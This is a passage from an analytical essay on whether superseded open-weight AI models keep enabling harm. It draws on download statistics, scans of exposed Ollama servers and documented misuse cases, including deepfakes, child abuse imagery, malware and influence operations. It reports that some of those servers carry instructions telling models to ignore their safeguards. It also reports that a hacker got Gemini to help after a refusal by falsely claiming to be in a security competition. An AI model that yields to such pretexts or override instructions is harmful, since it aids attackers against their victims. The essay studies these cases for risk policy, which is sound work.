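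The AI Wire reports that the summer review cautions that activity on the site does not measure API use or private deployment. It also identifies coding agents that fetch files directly from the site as a new source of traffic, which will make it even harder to infer human interest from download counts.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* used annotators to classify by type the models that ranked among the top 200 in any week. It then weighted each type by its downloads, counting each user at most once a day.

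| Type of model | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding and classification | 75.2% | 22.9% |
| Image generation | 0.3% | 23.0% |
| Text generation | 21.0% | 20.3% |

Excluding repeat downloads within a day, models that generate text or images make up over 40% of downloads among popular models, although embedding models dominate the raw download ranking.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is the clearest case of a superseded model that kept its users. Developers have published many better image models since, yet two re-uploads of it account for 2.4% and 1.1% of downloads in the paper's list of the most-downloaded models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Together they exceed DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8% in the year of its release. The re-uploads qualified for the list only because someone had put the old model on new pages. Copies like these also mean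 that the download count on a model's original page can understate its use. Image generation, unlike embedding, is a capability that people can plainly misuse.

The paper's long-run data show downloads spreading across more developers and then concentrating again. Before late 2022, the top 100 developers received over 90% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60%. The share going to developers outside the top 20 then grew from about 20% to more than half. Many of these developers were individuals adapting Stable Diffusion or repackaging other people's models. In 2025, concentration began to rise again as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. The middle phase matters most for permanence because when thousands of accounts hold adapted copies of a model, its installed base no longer depends on the original developer's page, and the developer's own download count becomes a poor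 guide to how many people have it.

### What people keep on their own servers

A scan of servers can show which models people have, not just which ones they download. The best such evidence concerns Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 of these open servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

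That number includes every server found at any point during the scan. About 36% of the servers appeared exactly once, while 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than a hundred times and made up nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier and separate count, found 10,600 open servers, of which 1,500 answered at least one test question. The number open at any one time is therefore probably tens of thousands at most.

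Llama ranked first, Qwen2 second and Gemma 2 third whether SentinelLABS counted servers, observations or days online. These names are an unreliable guide to a model's age. They suggest models from 2024 or earlier, but Ollama labels a model by its architecture, and later models often keep an earlier label. Qwen2.5 appears as "qwen2", and so do some smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 that DeepSeek built on Qwen. The Llama and Qwen2 counts therefore include newer models, and the scan cannot show how many.

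Gemma 2 is a clearer example because its successor is labeled separately. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, around the time the scan began, and Gemma 2 still ranked third over the whole period. This is direct evidence that people kept a superseded chat model on their machines while its replacement was free to download. It doesn't show how often they ran it, because a server lists every stored model, including those nobody has used for months.

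The scan also shows old and new models accumulating on the same servers. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. Llama and Qwen2 models were both present on 40,694 servers. SentinelLABS found that machines on home and telecom networks held more models on average but were less often running one, and suggested that their owners accumulate models over time and use them intermittently. Slow deletion would produce this pattern, though the average could also have risen because the mix of servers changed.

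Anyone who finds an open server can misuse its model without owning suitable hardware or downloading anything. The owner pays for the electricity, and no company monitors the requests. Most of the models are modest in size, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters, so they do little for someone who needs the largest open models. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about one in 900, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is higher, because the scan could read only the instructions that servers exposed.

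How closely these servers resemble the rest is unknown. The scan finds only servers whose owners opened Ollama to the internet, by mistake or on purpose, and misses those kept private.

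## Whether people who intend harm also move to newer models

Step 2 of the argument from obsolescence is that people who intend harm move to newer models along with everyone else. The evidence on this comes from cases that security researchers, journalists and AI companies have reported, because misusers are too few to show up in download counts. In some cases, misusers chose open-weight models that were one or two years old. In others they used current hosted models, and at least one operation combined a hosted model with locally run ones.

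### Why total use reveals little about misuse

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, 100 of whom intend harm, and 99% of the ordinary users leave for a newer model. The harm the old model still causes depends on whether the 100 misusers also leave.

| | Before | After, if misusers leave at the same rate | After, if all misusers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 999,900 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Misusers | 100 | 1 | 100 |
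| All users | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| Misusers' share | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |

Total use falls by about 99% whether misusers leave at the same rate as other users or all stay, but a hundred times as many misusers remain if they all stay. The two remaining totals differ by only 99 users, or about 1%, which is too small a difference to detect from Hugging Face's download counts.

If all the misusers stay while other users leave, their share of users rises from 0.01% to about 1%, but their number does not change. If each of them does as much harm as before, the model causes as much harm as it did when it was popular.

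When ordinary users leave an old model, the number of people who use it to do harm does not necessarily fall. Usage data give a fair estimate of the fraction of ordinary users who stay. The argument from obsolescence assumes that about the same fraction of people who intend harm stay, but public data do not show whether this is true. Their number could even grow if the old model gained a good reputation among criminals and attracted new ones.

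### What misusers want from a model

Ordinary users mostly want good answers, low prices and support, which draw them towards newer models. Misusers want some of the same things but have other concerns too. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*, a security company's account of AI in criminal forums, describes chatbots whose sellers all promise anonymity, freedom from censorship and help with malicious code. One of them, WormGPT, appeared in 2023. According to the security firm Cybersixgill, its seller advertised that the service stored no conversations, so police who infiltrated it would have none to collect.

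| What the user wants | Who wants it | Which models it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible output | Ordinary users, and misusers with difficult tasks | Newer |
| Output that is good enough | Misusers with easy tasks, such as writing scam emails | Neither, since an older model will do |
| Support and updates | Mainly ordinary users | Newer |
| No refusals | Mainly misusers | Open-weight models of any age |
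| No logging, or offline use | Misusers, and some businesses with private data | Open-weight models of any age |
| Tools that are already set up | Both | Whatever the user has now, which is often older |

Most of what misusers in particular want gives them a reason to choose open-weight models over hosted ones, but not to choose old models over new ones. Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests or log them, for example, can use an open-weight model released last week.

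The main reason to keep a particular old model is to avoid repeating the work of adapting it. Businesses have the same reason, so this alone does not make misusers keep old models longer than other committed users do.

Attackers who use hosted models risk being exposed by the provider's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-backed group that asked Gemini, Google's hosted model, for help with a script. The script contained an encryption key and the address of the server that controlled the group's malware, and Google used this information to disrupt the campaign. Google would not have received the script if the group had run a model on its own machine.

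Not every misuser can make that choice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes sorting potential misusers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A scammer with little skill and an ordinary laptop may dislike having their activity logged but still depend on someone else's service. A state agency with its own servers and staff can run almost any open-weight model, old or new.

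### Recorded misuse of older open-weight models

WormGPT is the clearest early case of a harmful service using an older model. Its developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that WormGPT had run on GPT-J 6B since it launched. GPT-J is an open-weight language model from 2021 (Tom's Hardware, *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend*), so it was about two years old, and Meta had already released the first Llama. WormGPT still had roughly 200 paying customers, according to the developer, and licences cost between 500 and 5,000 euros.

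ChatGPT was free at the time, so these customers apparently cared more about avoiding refusals than about quality. But they may not have known how old the model was, and the seller's claim is the only evidence that WormGPT was based on GPT-J. Trend Micro warns that some criminal chatbots may pass requests to ChatGPT with a prompt that gets past its safeguards, in which case their customers were using a current hosted model without knowing it. WormGPT's developer told Krebs on Security that it was no different from other uncensored models or from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed.

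Soon after the launch, he began blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects. He could do this because his customers rented access to a hosted service. The restrictions did not affect GPT-J, which anyone could still download and run without them.

In the best-known case, researchers from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science and other institutions adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters, according to Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibit military use, and the company called this use unauthorised.

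It is unclear which Llama the ChatBIT researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama. Llama 2 came out that July. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also mentions Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. Cheung dates the ChatBIT paper to March 2024, while Pomfret and Pang date it to June. If the researchers used the first Llama, it was 13 to 16 months old by then and Meta had already replaced it. If they used Llama 2, it was 8 to 11 months old and may have been Meta's newest open model when they did the work, because Llama 3 came out in April 2024.

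Either version was out of date when Reuters published its report in November 2024. Meta replied that the role of a single outdated version was irrelevant (Fortune, 2024). An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, called the first Llama "ancient by AI standards" and added that China had many models of its own that matched or surpassed American ones.

The availability of Chinese models is the stronger of these two points. If the researchers could have built the same tool on a Chinese model, Llama made little difference to them. Llama's age doesn't show this, because they chose it anyway and considered the result good enough. But their test was not demanding. According to Cheung, they compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a March 2023 model also built on Llama 13B. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, told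 Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records was "a drop in the ocean". The case shows that a military can find an older model useful for research, but not that the model did any harm.

Other Chinese researchers used models that Meta had certainly replaced. Cheung describes an October 2024 paper by researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised the score for their jamming strategy by 25 to 31%. Llama 2 was 15 months old by then, and Meta had since released Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2. The researchers may have begun before some of these came out, since papers take months to write and publish.

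Cheung also reports that Chinese researchers adapting Llama have built training data from classified documents. No army would send such documents to a foreign company's servers, so a newer hosted model could not have replaced Llama for this work, however good it was.

Criminal and state hackers have also used open models, though not always old ones. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine. The malware prompted Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to write Windows commands that would collect documents and information about the infected computer, then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers. Google said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in live operations. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the same model in its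 entry on the malware.

Alibaba began releasing the Qwen2.5 family in September 2024, so the model was at most nine months old. Alibaba had started replacing it with Qwen3 only two months earlier. APT28 also didn't run its own copy. The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, probably with stolen access keys, so Hugging Face could have blocked the keys or stopped running the model. The attackers therefore gained nothing from the fact that the weights can't be recalled, although they could have prevented such a shutdown by running the model on their own server.

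CopyCop, a Russian influence network that impersonates news outlets, ran AI models on its own servers. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks online threats, identified two uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B, altered so that they no longer refuse requests, that CopyCop was probably using to write articles. Llama 3 was 17 months old when Recorded Future published this in September 2025, and Meta had released several newer versions, including Llama 4. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* contrasts running these models with relying on Western AI providers, so the network's operators appear to have preferred an older model that they controlled.

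| Case | Model | Approximate age | Had the developer released a successor? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, July 2023 | GPT-J 6B | 2 years | Other developers had released better models | The seller's own account |
| ChatBIT, March or June 2024 | First Llama or Llama 2, 13B | 8 to 16 months | Yes for the first Llama, uncertain for Llama 2 | A published paper, but reports conflict on the version |
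| Radar jamming study, October 2024 | Llama 2 | 15 months | Yes | A published paper |
| APT28 malware, June 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Up to 9 months | Yes, but only two months earlier | Analysis of the malware |
| CopyCop, September 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 17 months | Yes | Researchers' assessment that its use was likely |

These cases contradict the strongest version of step 2, that misusers switch to the newest models as soon as they appear. They do not show that misusers keep using older models after other people have left them, because by Trišović's estimates, scientists would typically still be adopting models of these ages in growing numbers. Each case also records a choice at only one time. To estimate b, researchers would need to follow the same misusers for years and see whether they switched.

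### Recorded misuse of current hosted models

AI companies have reported many cases of malicious users choosing hosted models despite the refusals and logging. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, state-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran and China used Gemini at every stage of their attacks, from researching targets to stealing data. One suspected Chinese group used it to study cloud systems that it did not know how to attack. A better model probably matters most to attackers in that position, because they cannot easily spot and correct a weaker model's mistakes. In November 2025, Anthropic also reported an espionage campaign that relied on its hosted Claude models.

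Some malware uses current models without the attacker having to choose one. Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that uses Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it. The program requests the model under a label ending in "-latest", which Google interprets as a way to keep the malware working after Google retires older versions. An attacker who has an open-weight model on disk does not need this precaution. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device, and disabled the accounts involved. Another program, QUIETVAULT, which attackers have used in real operations, searches for secrets using whatever AI tools the victim has already installed.

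OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT and OpenAI's API to run a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. They generated advertisements and ran a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. They also used ChatGPT for routine office work, and some told it they were scammers when asking for tax advice. They do not seem to have worried much about OpenAI logging their use, and they probably behave like ordinary customers who use whatever is prominent and easy. The report also describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. These accounts were used to translate material and write comments for fake supporters to post.

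Rybar and CopyCop were doing similar work for Russian interests in the second half of 2025, but Rybar used a hosted American model, while CopyCop apparently ran an older open-weight one. The kind of misuse is therefore not enough to predict which model a group will choose.

People who intend harm have continued to use hosted models in 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of Chinese origin that used ChatGPT in a covert campaign against the building of data centres in the United States. Its operators may have done so despite knowing that OpenAI had exposed similar networks before.

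It is less clear how much these people needed a current model. OpenAI (2025) said in October that it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive abilities. If attackers were mainly saving time on familiar work, an older model might have saved them much of the same time. This could change as the newest models become better at attacks. Zhang notes that Anthropic has since withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns, which suggests that the best models may now help attackers in ways that older ones cannot.

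OpenAI describes these cases as uses of ChatGPT and does not name the version. Hosted services usually move their users to newer versions, so a misuser who stays with one service gets newer models without deciding to. This supports step 2 for people who already use hosted services. It is weak evidence about someone with an open-weight model, because nobody else can update that person's copy.

### Which cases come to light

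AI companies can search their own logs for misuse, but nobody has logs of what people do with a model on a private machine. Reported cases therefore overstate the role of hosted models. Suppose 100 groups misuse language models, half through hosted services and half with private copies. If companies detect 40% of the hosted cases and researchers happen to find 2% of the private ones, the public will hear of 20 hosted cases and one private case. Hosted models will then account for about 95% of reported cases but only 50% of actual misuse.

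The private cases that come to light are unusual too. The researchers who built ChatBIT published a paper, WormGPT's seller advertised on public forums, and APT28's malware contained the name of its model. A careful group that kept an old model offline would leave none of these traces. Even a victim may not know which model was used, since it is usually hard to tell from an article or email.

Other biases may work in the opposite direction. Chinese military researchers' use of an American model is newsworthy however old the model is, but few newspapers would report that the same researchers had adopted a newer Chinese one. Reports by AI companies also depend heavily on what users told the model. OpenAI notes that the scammers' inputs suggested they were dealing with hundreds of victims at a time, but it could not verify this. Threat reports undercount the cases in which safeguards worked,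 because people who gave up after a chatbot refused to help leave no campaign to investigate.

Because of these biases, counts of reported cases can't show how many misusers stay with old models. The cases do show that misusers make each kind of choice, and some document in detail how they react to safeguards.

### Do better-guarded models draw misusers away?

For an attacker, a newer model that refuses a harmful request can't replace an older one that carries it out, even if the newer model is far more capable at everything else. This is a reason to doubt Eiras and colleagues' expectation that attackers would leave older models for newer ones with stronger safeguards.

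The most detailed example is in OpenAI's February 2026 report. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status report covered most points in the original plan, and investigators found matching hashtags and memes online. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

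CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, thinks the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign. The user's reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but OpenAI's account does not give their versions, so the case does not show whether the group fell back on an old model. It does show that people who have open-weight models can continue after a refusal. The refusal may have withheld little, since the user had already drafted the plan and wanted help refining it. The campaign achieved almost nothing. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views.

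Some misusers respond to a refusal by trying again on the same model. Google describes a Chinese-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a safety response. The hacker then claimed to be in a security competition, and Gemini gave useful help. Other misusers posed as students. Google later disabled the hacker's accounts and strengthened its safeguards, but by then the hacker had used the same pretext to get help with phishing and other attacks. The hacker kept using the newer model only because its safeguards had failed, so an attacker's move to a newer model is not evidence of reduced harm.

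Monitoring supports the argument of Eiras and colleagues better than refusals do. The Iranian hackers who pasted their server address into Gemini lost part of their operation because they were using a model that Google could watch. After ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, the same user kept asking it to edit reports that described more than 100 tactics for harassing and silencing critics. OpenAI learned from these reports of an effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and traced some of it to websites it already knew. If the user had worked only with local models, OpenAI would have had no such record. A better-guarded model can therefore reduce harm by attracting misusers and exposing them, if they trust it with incriminating information.

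This benefit covers only the work that misusers do on the hosted model. OpenAI could ban the account, but it had no control over the local copies of DeepSeek and Qwen. According to the report, people running such operations may use different models at different stages. They can use the best hosted model for translation, editing and other innocent-looking tasks, and an open-weight model for requests the hosted one would refuse. These people add the newer model without giving up the old one, contrary to what step 2 assumes. They may send the old model only a few requests a month, too few to show up in usage counts, and still depend on it for the part of the work that does the harm.

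## Which harms fade as defences improve and which do not

Someone who keeps an old model can do harm with it only if it is still good enough for the purpose. An image generator that could produce a convincing fake photograph in 2022 can produce the same photograph today, but a program that could break into a company's network in 2022 may fail against the company's current defences.

### When a model stays dangerous

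Let c be the level of capability that a model gives the person using it, and let θ(t) be the level that a particular harm requires at time t. The model stays dangerous for that harm as long as

c ≥ θ(t)

The threshold θ for a fixed-threshold harm stays the same however good newer models become. In a contested harm, the attacker has to do better than a defender, so θ rises as defenders improve. Neither case depends on how many people use the model.

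Suppose a model has a capability of 60 on some scale and loses 90% of its users every year. One harm always requires a capability of at least 50. Another requires 50 at release, but defenders raise that threshold by 8 points a year.

| Years since release | Users | Capability (c) | Fixed threshold | Contested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
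| 2 | 10,000 | 60 | 50 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 74 |

The model stops being useful for the contested harm after 15 months, when the threshold passes 60, however many people still use it. For the fixed-threshold harm, it remains just as useful to each user even after the number of users falls from a million to a thousand.

In practice, people can raise c after release by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools. The threshold also depends on the user, because a trained virologist needs much less help than a novice.

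In a contested harm, each target also has its own threshold. Suppose one in ten targets in the example never improves its defences. The average threshold still rises to about 72 by the third year, but the threshold for those targets stays at 50, and the old model keeps working against them. Attackers can look for weak targets, so the average threshold is a poor guide to the remaining harm.

### Fake sexual images

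Fake sexual images of real people are the clearest fixed-threshold harm. The image only has to look realistic enough to humiliate the person it shows or satisfy the person who made it. A later, better image generator doesn't make the old image less harmful.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that this threshold was crossed in 2022. Before then, making such images took skill with photo-editing software, or with early AI tools whose results were often unconvincing. In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted service. OpenAI had filtered sexual images out of the training data, and it blocked prompts that named celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make fake sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

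Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion four months later. The model's training data, taken from the web, contained a substantial amount of pornography, and users could easily switch off its filter for sexual images. Models derived from it became effective tools for making fake sexual images.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a rare test of whether people who misuse a model will move to a better-guarded successor. Stability AI released it in late 2022 and excluded pornography from its training data. According to TechInformed, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, then saw people on the dark web complain that their task had become harder. But they could keep using version 1.5 instead of switching.

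Downloads from Civitai, a site for sharing adapted image models, show which versions of Stable Diffusion people preferred. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) lists the site's 30 most-downloaded adapters in January 2025, which are small files that modify a larger model, for example to add a drawing style or a person's likeness. At least 22 of the 30 were for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and none was labelled for version 2.

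This list is limited evidence because it ranks lifetime downloads, which favour old models, and many of the adapters had ordinary purposes such as drawing better hands. Users may also have avoided version 2 for reasons unrelated to pornography. Still, the site's users largely passed over a newer model with stronger safeguards. This case does not support Eiras and colleagues' expectation that safer new models would draw attackers away from old ones.

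### Have newer image models displaced Stable Diffusion 1.5?

People readily adopted newer image models that suited them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models that people had adapted to depict identifiable individuals. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

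Uploads of these models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image generator that produced better images than earlier open models. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 a month.

Hawkins and colleagues then examined a smaller set of models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, and judged from each model's name and description whether the model was for making deepfakes. Flux had been available for only a few months, but its deepfake models already outnumbered those for Stable Diffusion and had nearly as many downloads on Civitai. This smaller set accounts for only about a tenth of the "Celebrity" models' downloads, so it may not represent the rest.

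For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected posts for 41 days from late January 2026 from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. They identified 24,105 AI-generated items and estimated which models had produced them.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly downloads of the base model on Hugging Face, around the start of 2025 (Hawkins and colleagues) | Over 3 million (version 1.5 only) | 1.1 million (Flux.1-Dev) |
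| Deepfake models in the smaller set, to December 2024 (Hawkins and colleagues) | 810 | 1,271 |
| Downloads of those models on Civitai (Hawkins and colleagues) | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Share of sexual images on the 4chan board, early 2026 (Cui and colleagues) | About 42% | 15.3% |

Newer models now account for a large part of this activity, but in early 2026, more than three years after its first release, the Stable Diffusion family was still the largest source of images in the 4chan study.

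It is less certain that version 1.5 itself is still heavily used for abuse. The 42% covers the whole family, including Stable Diffusion XL, a successor from 2023. The attribution also relies on a commercial detector, which may misidentify the model that made an image. Re-uploads of version 1.5 were still among the most-downloaded models in 2025, but download counts don't show what people used them for. The evidence that people still use old image generators as a group for abuse is stronger than the evidence for any figure specific to version 1.5.

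The Stable Diffusion family may have stayed in use partly because its hardware requirements are modest. Cui and colleagues put Stable Diffusion XL's memory requirement at 8 gigabytes on a graphics card, which many home computers have. An older, smaller model can therefore be the practical choice even for someone who would prefer a newer one.

A few people also produce a large part of the material. The most active person on the 4chan board made 780 items, about 3% of the total, and one Civitai user uploaded 975 of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. A model could lose nearly all its users and still be used by people like these.

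### Child sexual abuse material

Offenders who make child sexual abuse images follow a similar pattern, although the evidence on model versions is thinner. IWF's *AI CSAM Report Update* (2024) found that more of them were moving to newer image models, but only 35% of the adapted models shared on one dark web forum were for a particular newer base model. The rest were for older ones. IWF withheld the names of the models, so its figures don't show how many were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of the older adapted models also worked with the newer base model, which makes the split less clear.

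Forum members dismissed the safety features of newer models and expected further training to override them. If they were right, safeguards in a newer open model do little to reduce harm from people who know how to remove them.

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that these offenders still prefer open models. Its analysts have seen forum members warn each other against hosted tools, which could help police trace them, and some forums ban people who try to use such tools for this purpose. For this group, even a very good hosted model is a poor substitute for an open one, but an open model of any age would do.

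The adapted models also remain usable after their base model loses popularity. In December 2025 IWF found 202 of them on a single forum, including some that offenders had trained on images of known victims. One of those victims, whom IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties, and offenders can still use such models to make new images of her as a child. The files are small and run offline. Wagner and Cetinic report that about 5,000 models reappeared on Hugging Face after Civitai banned deepfakes of real people.

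Hosted tools can cause this harm too. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's AI model, to generate 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. But xAI can fix Grok or switch it off, which limits how long the harm lasts.

### Video and the limits of old models

AI-generated video of child sexual abuse shows how quickly a harm can grow when open models first become capable enough to cause it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. According to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, developers released several open-weight video models in 2025 and offenders began using them immediately. IWF cautions that its count also depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

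Cui and colleagues attribute 66.5% of the videos on the 4chan board to Wan, a family of open video models from Alibaba. An image generator from 2022 could not have made these videos. Misusers therefore moved quickly to newer models when those models could do something the old ones couldn't.

The older video models did not disappear, however. Kamachee and colleagues searched several online communities for posts about ten families of open video models. In Reddit forums devoted to sexual content, Stable Video Diffusion, from 2023, accounted for 45.5% of the results and Wan for 40.1%. These results include posts from earlier years, so they probably overstate current use of Stable Video Diffusion. On Civitai, where the researchers could count videos rather than search results, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos.

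In their data, a model's popularity among ordinary users was also a poor guide to its use for sexual content. Mochi 1, another open video model, made up 13.6% of the results for ordinary models on Civitai and its archive but only 0.7% of the results for sexual ones.

Most defences against these images leave c and θ unchanged. A website can use a detector to find and remove fake images, which limits how far they spread, but detectors miss some. In the 4chan study, a general detector caught 13,539 of the 15,902 abusive images. Cui and colleagues had to train a second detector for the rest, which were real photographs with only the clothing altered.

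Even perfect detection would not undo the harm to someone whose classmates had already seen the image. Governments can instead act against the people who make such images. In early 2026 the UK Parliament was considering a bill that would make it a crime to possess a model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Such a law could deter some users of old models, although offenders who work offline are hard to find. Kamachee and colleagues argue that even obstacles determined people can overcome reduce harm by putting off others.

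### Biological weapons

Help with making a biological weapon is probably also a fixed-threshold harm. The main uncertainty is whether any outdated open model helps enough to matter.

Hong and co-authors (February 2026) tested this kind of help in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet only on a series of tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. About four people (5.2%) in the language-model group completed the core sequence, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference is not statistically significant.

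With such small numbers, a substantial effect is still possible. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. The language-model group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make most novices competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

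Results on written tests are more worrying. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it and other models on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two other open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

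DeepSeek and Moonshot have both released newer models since. If a near-expert score on that test were enough to make a model dangerous, at least two superseded open models would already be dangerous, and people could keep using them indefinitely. But a written test leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as handling cells without contaminating them. Nearly all the novices in Hong's trial failed to finish, even though they had models from the same period.

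The evidence therefore does not show that any superseded open model crosses the threshold for a novice. People with training could make better use of correct advice, so a weaker model might be enough for them, but they would also need the advice less.

The lack of proof offers only limited reassurance. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

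Open models are six months to a year behind closed ones, so an open model would match Claude Opus 4.6 between August 2026 and February 2027. If that level is above the threshold, the model would remain dangerous after newer ones replaced it.

Defences could still make an attack harder. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences. If every company did this well, an attacker would have to make the DNA without them, which takes more skill and equipment. But an attacker can order from any company that doesn't check, so checking helps little until almost all of them do it. That requires agreement between many governments and firms, which the release of a better AI model does not automatically bring about.

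Vaccines raise the level of capability needed to cause a given amount of harm with a pathogen, though they don't make the pathogen harder to produce. They also take time to develop and distribute. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December, but manufacturing and distributing enough doses for most of the world took far longer. A vaccine also protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker with a choice of pathogens would face a higher threshold only for some of them.

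A new chatbot can displace an old one within weeks, while biological defences improve over years, partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. So if an open model did cross the threshold, its falling popularity would not mean the danger had passed.

### Cyber attacks and the defenders' head start

The argument from obsolescence is much stronger for cyber attacks. If an old model can find certain flaws in a piece of software, a defender with a newer model can find and fix those flaws and probably others, which would leave the old model with nothing to find.

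Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), explain why defenders might usually have the newer model. The falling cost of training lets more people obtain a model of a given ability (the access effect), but it also lets the organisations with the most computing power train even better models (the performance effect). Attackers with modest resources gain new abilities only after large developers have had them for some time and could have used them to prepare defences.

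Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments can't contain a dangerous capability for long, but they can adapt in the period between its first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. For cyber attacks, that means finding and fixing flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to prepare for a new capability before it appears in an open model. They have had longer to prepare against older open models, which are further behind.

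Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly defenders put protection in place. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models this as a race. Defenders receive a new model first and finish deploying protection after a random time, at an average rate of d per year. Attackers may obtain an equivalent model by other means, such as stealing it, at a rate of λ per year. After τ years, the developer publishes the model for everyone. The chance that a given defender finishes before either of the other events is

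P = d / (d + λ) × (1 − e^(−(d + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that, if nobody ever publishes the model, the defender finishes before the attacker obtains it by other means. The bracket is the chance that one of them succeeds before publication. If τ is the lag between closed and open models, the same formula gives a defender's chance of being ready before an open model catches up.

The paper assumes that λ is 0.95, so attackers would take a little over a year on average. With that value and a lag of 4 to 7 months, the formula gives the following results.

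| Average time to deploy protection | Open model catches up after 4 months | Open model catches up after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 42% | 56% |
| 2 months | 78% | 85% |

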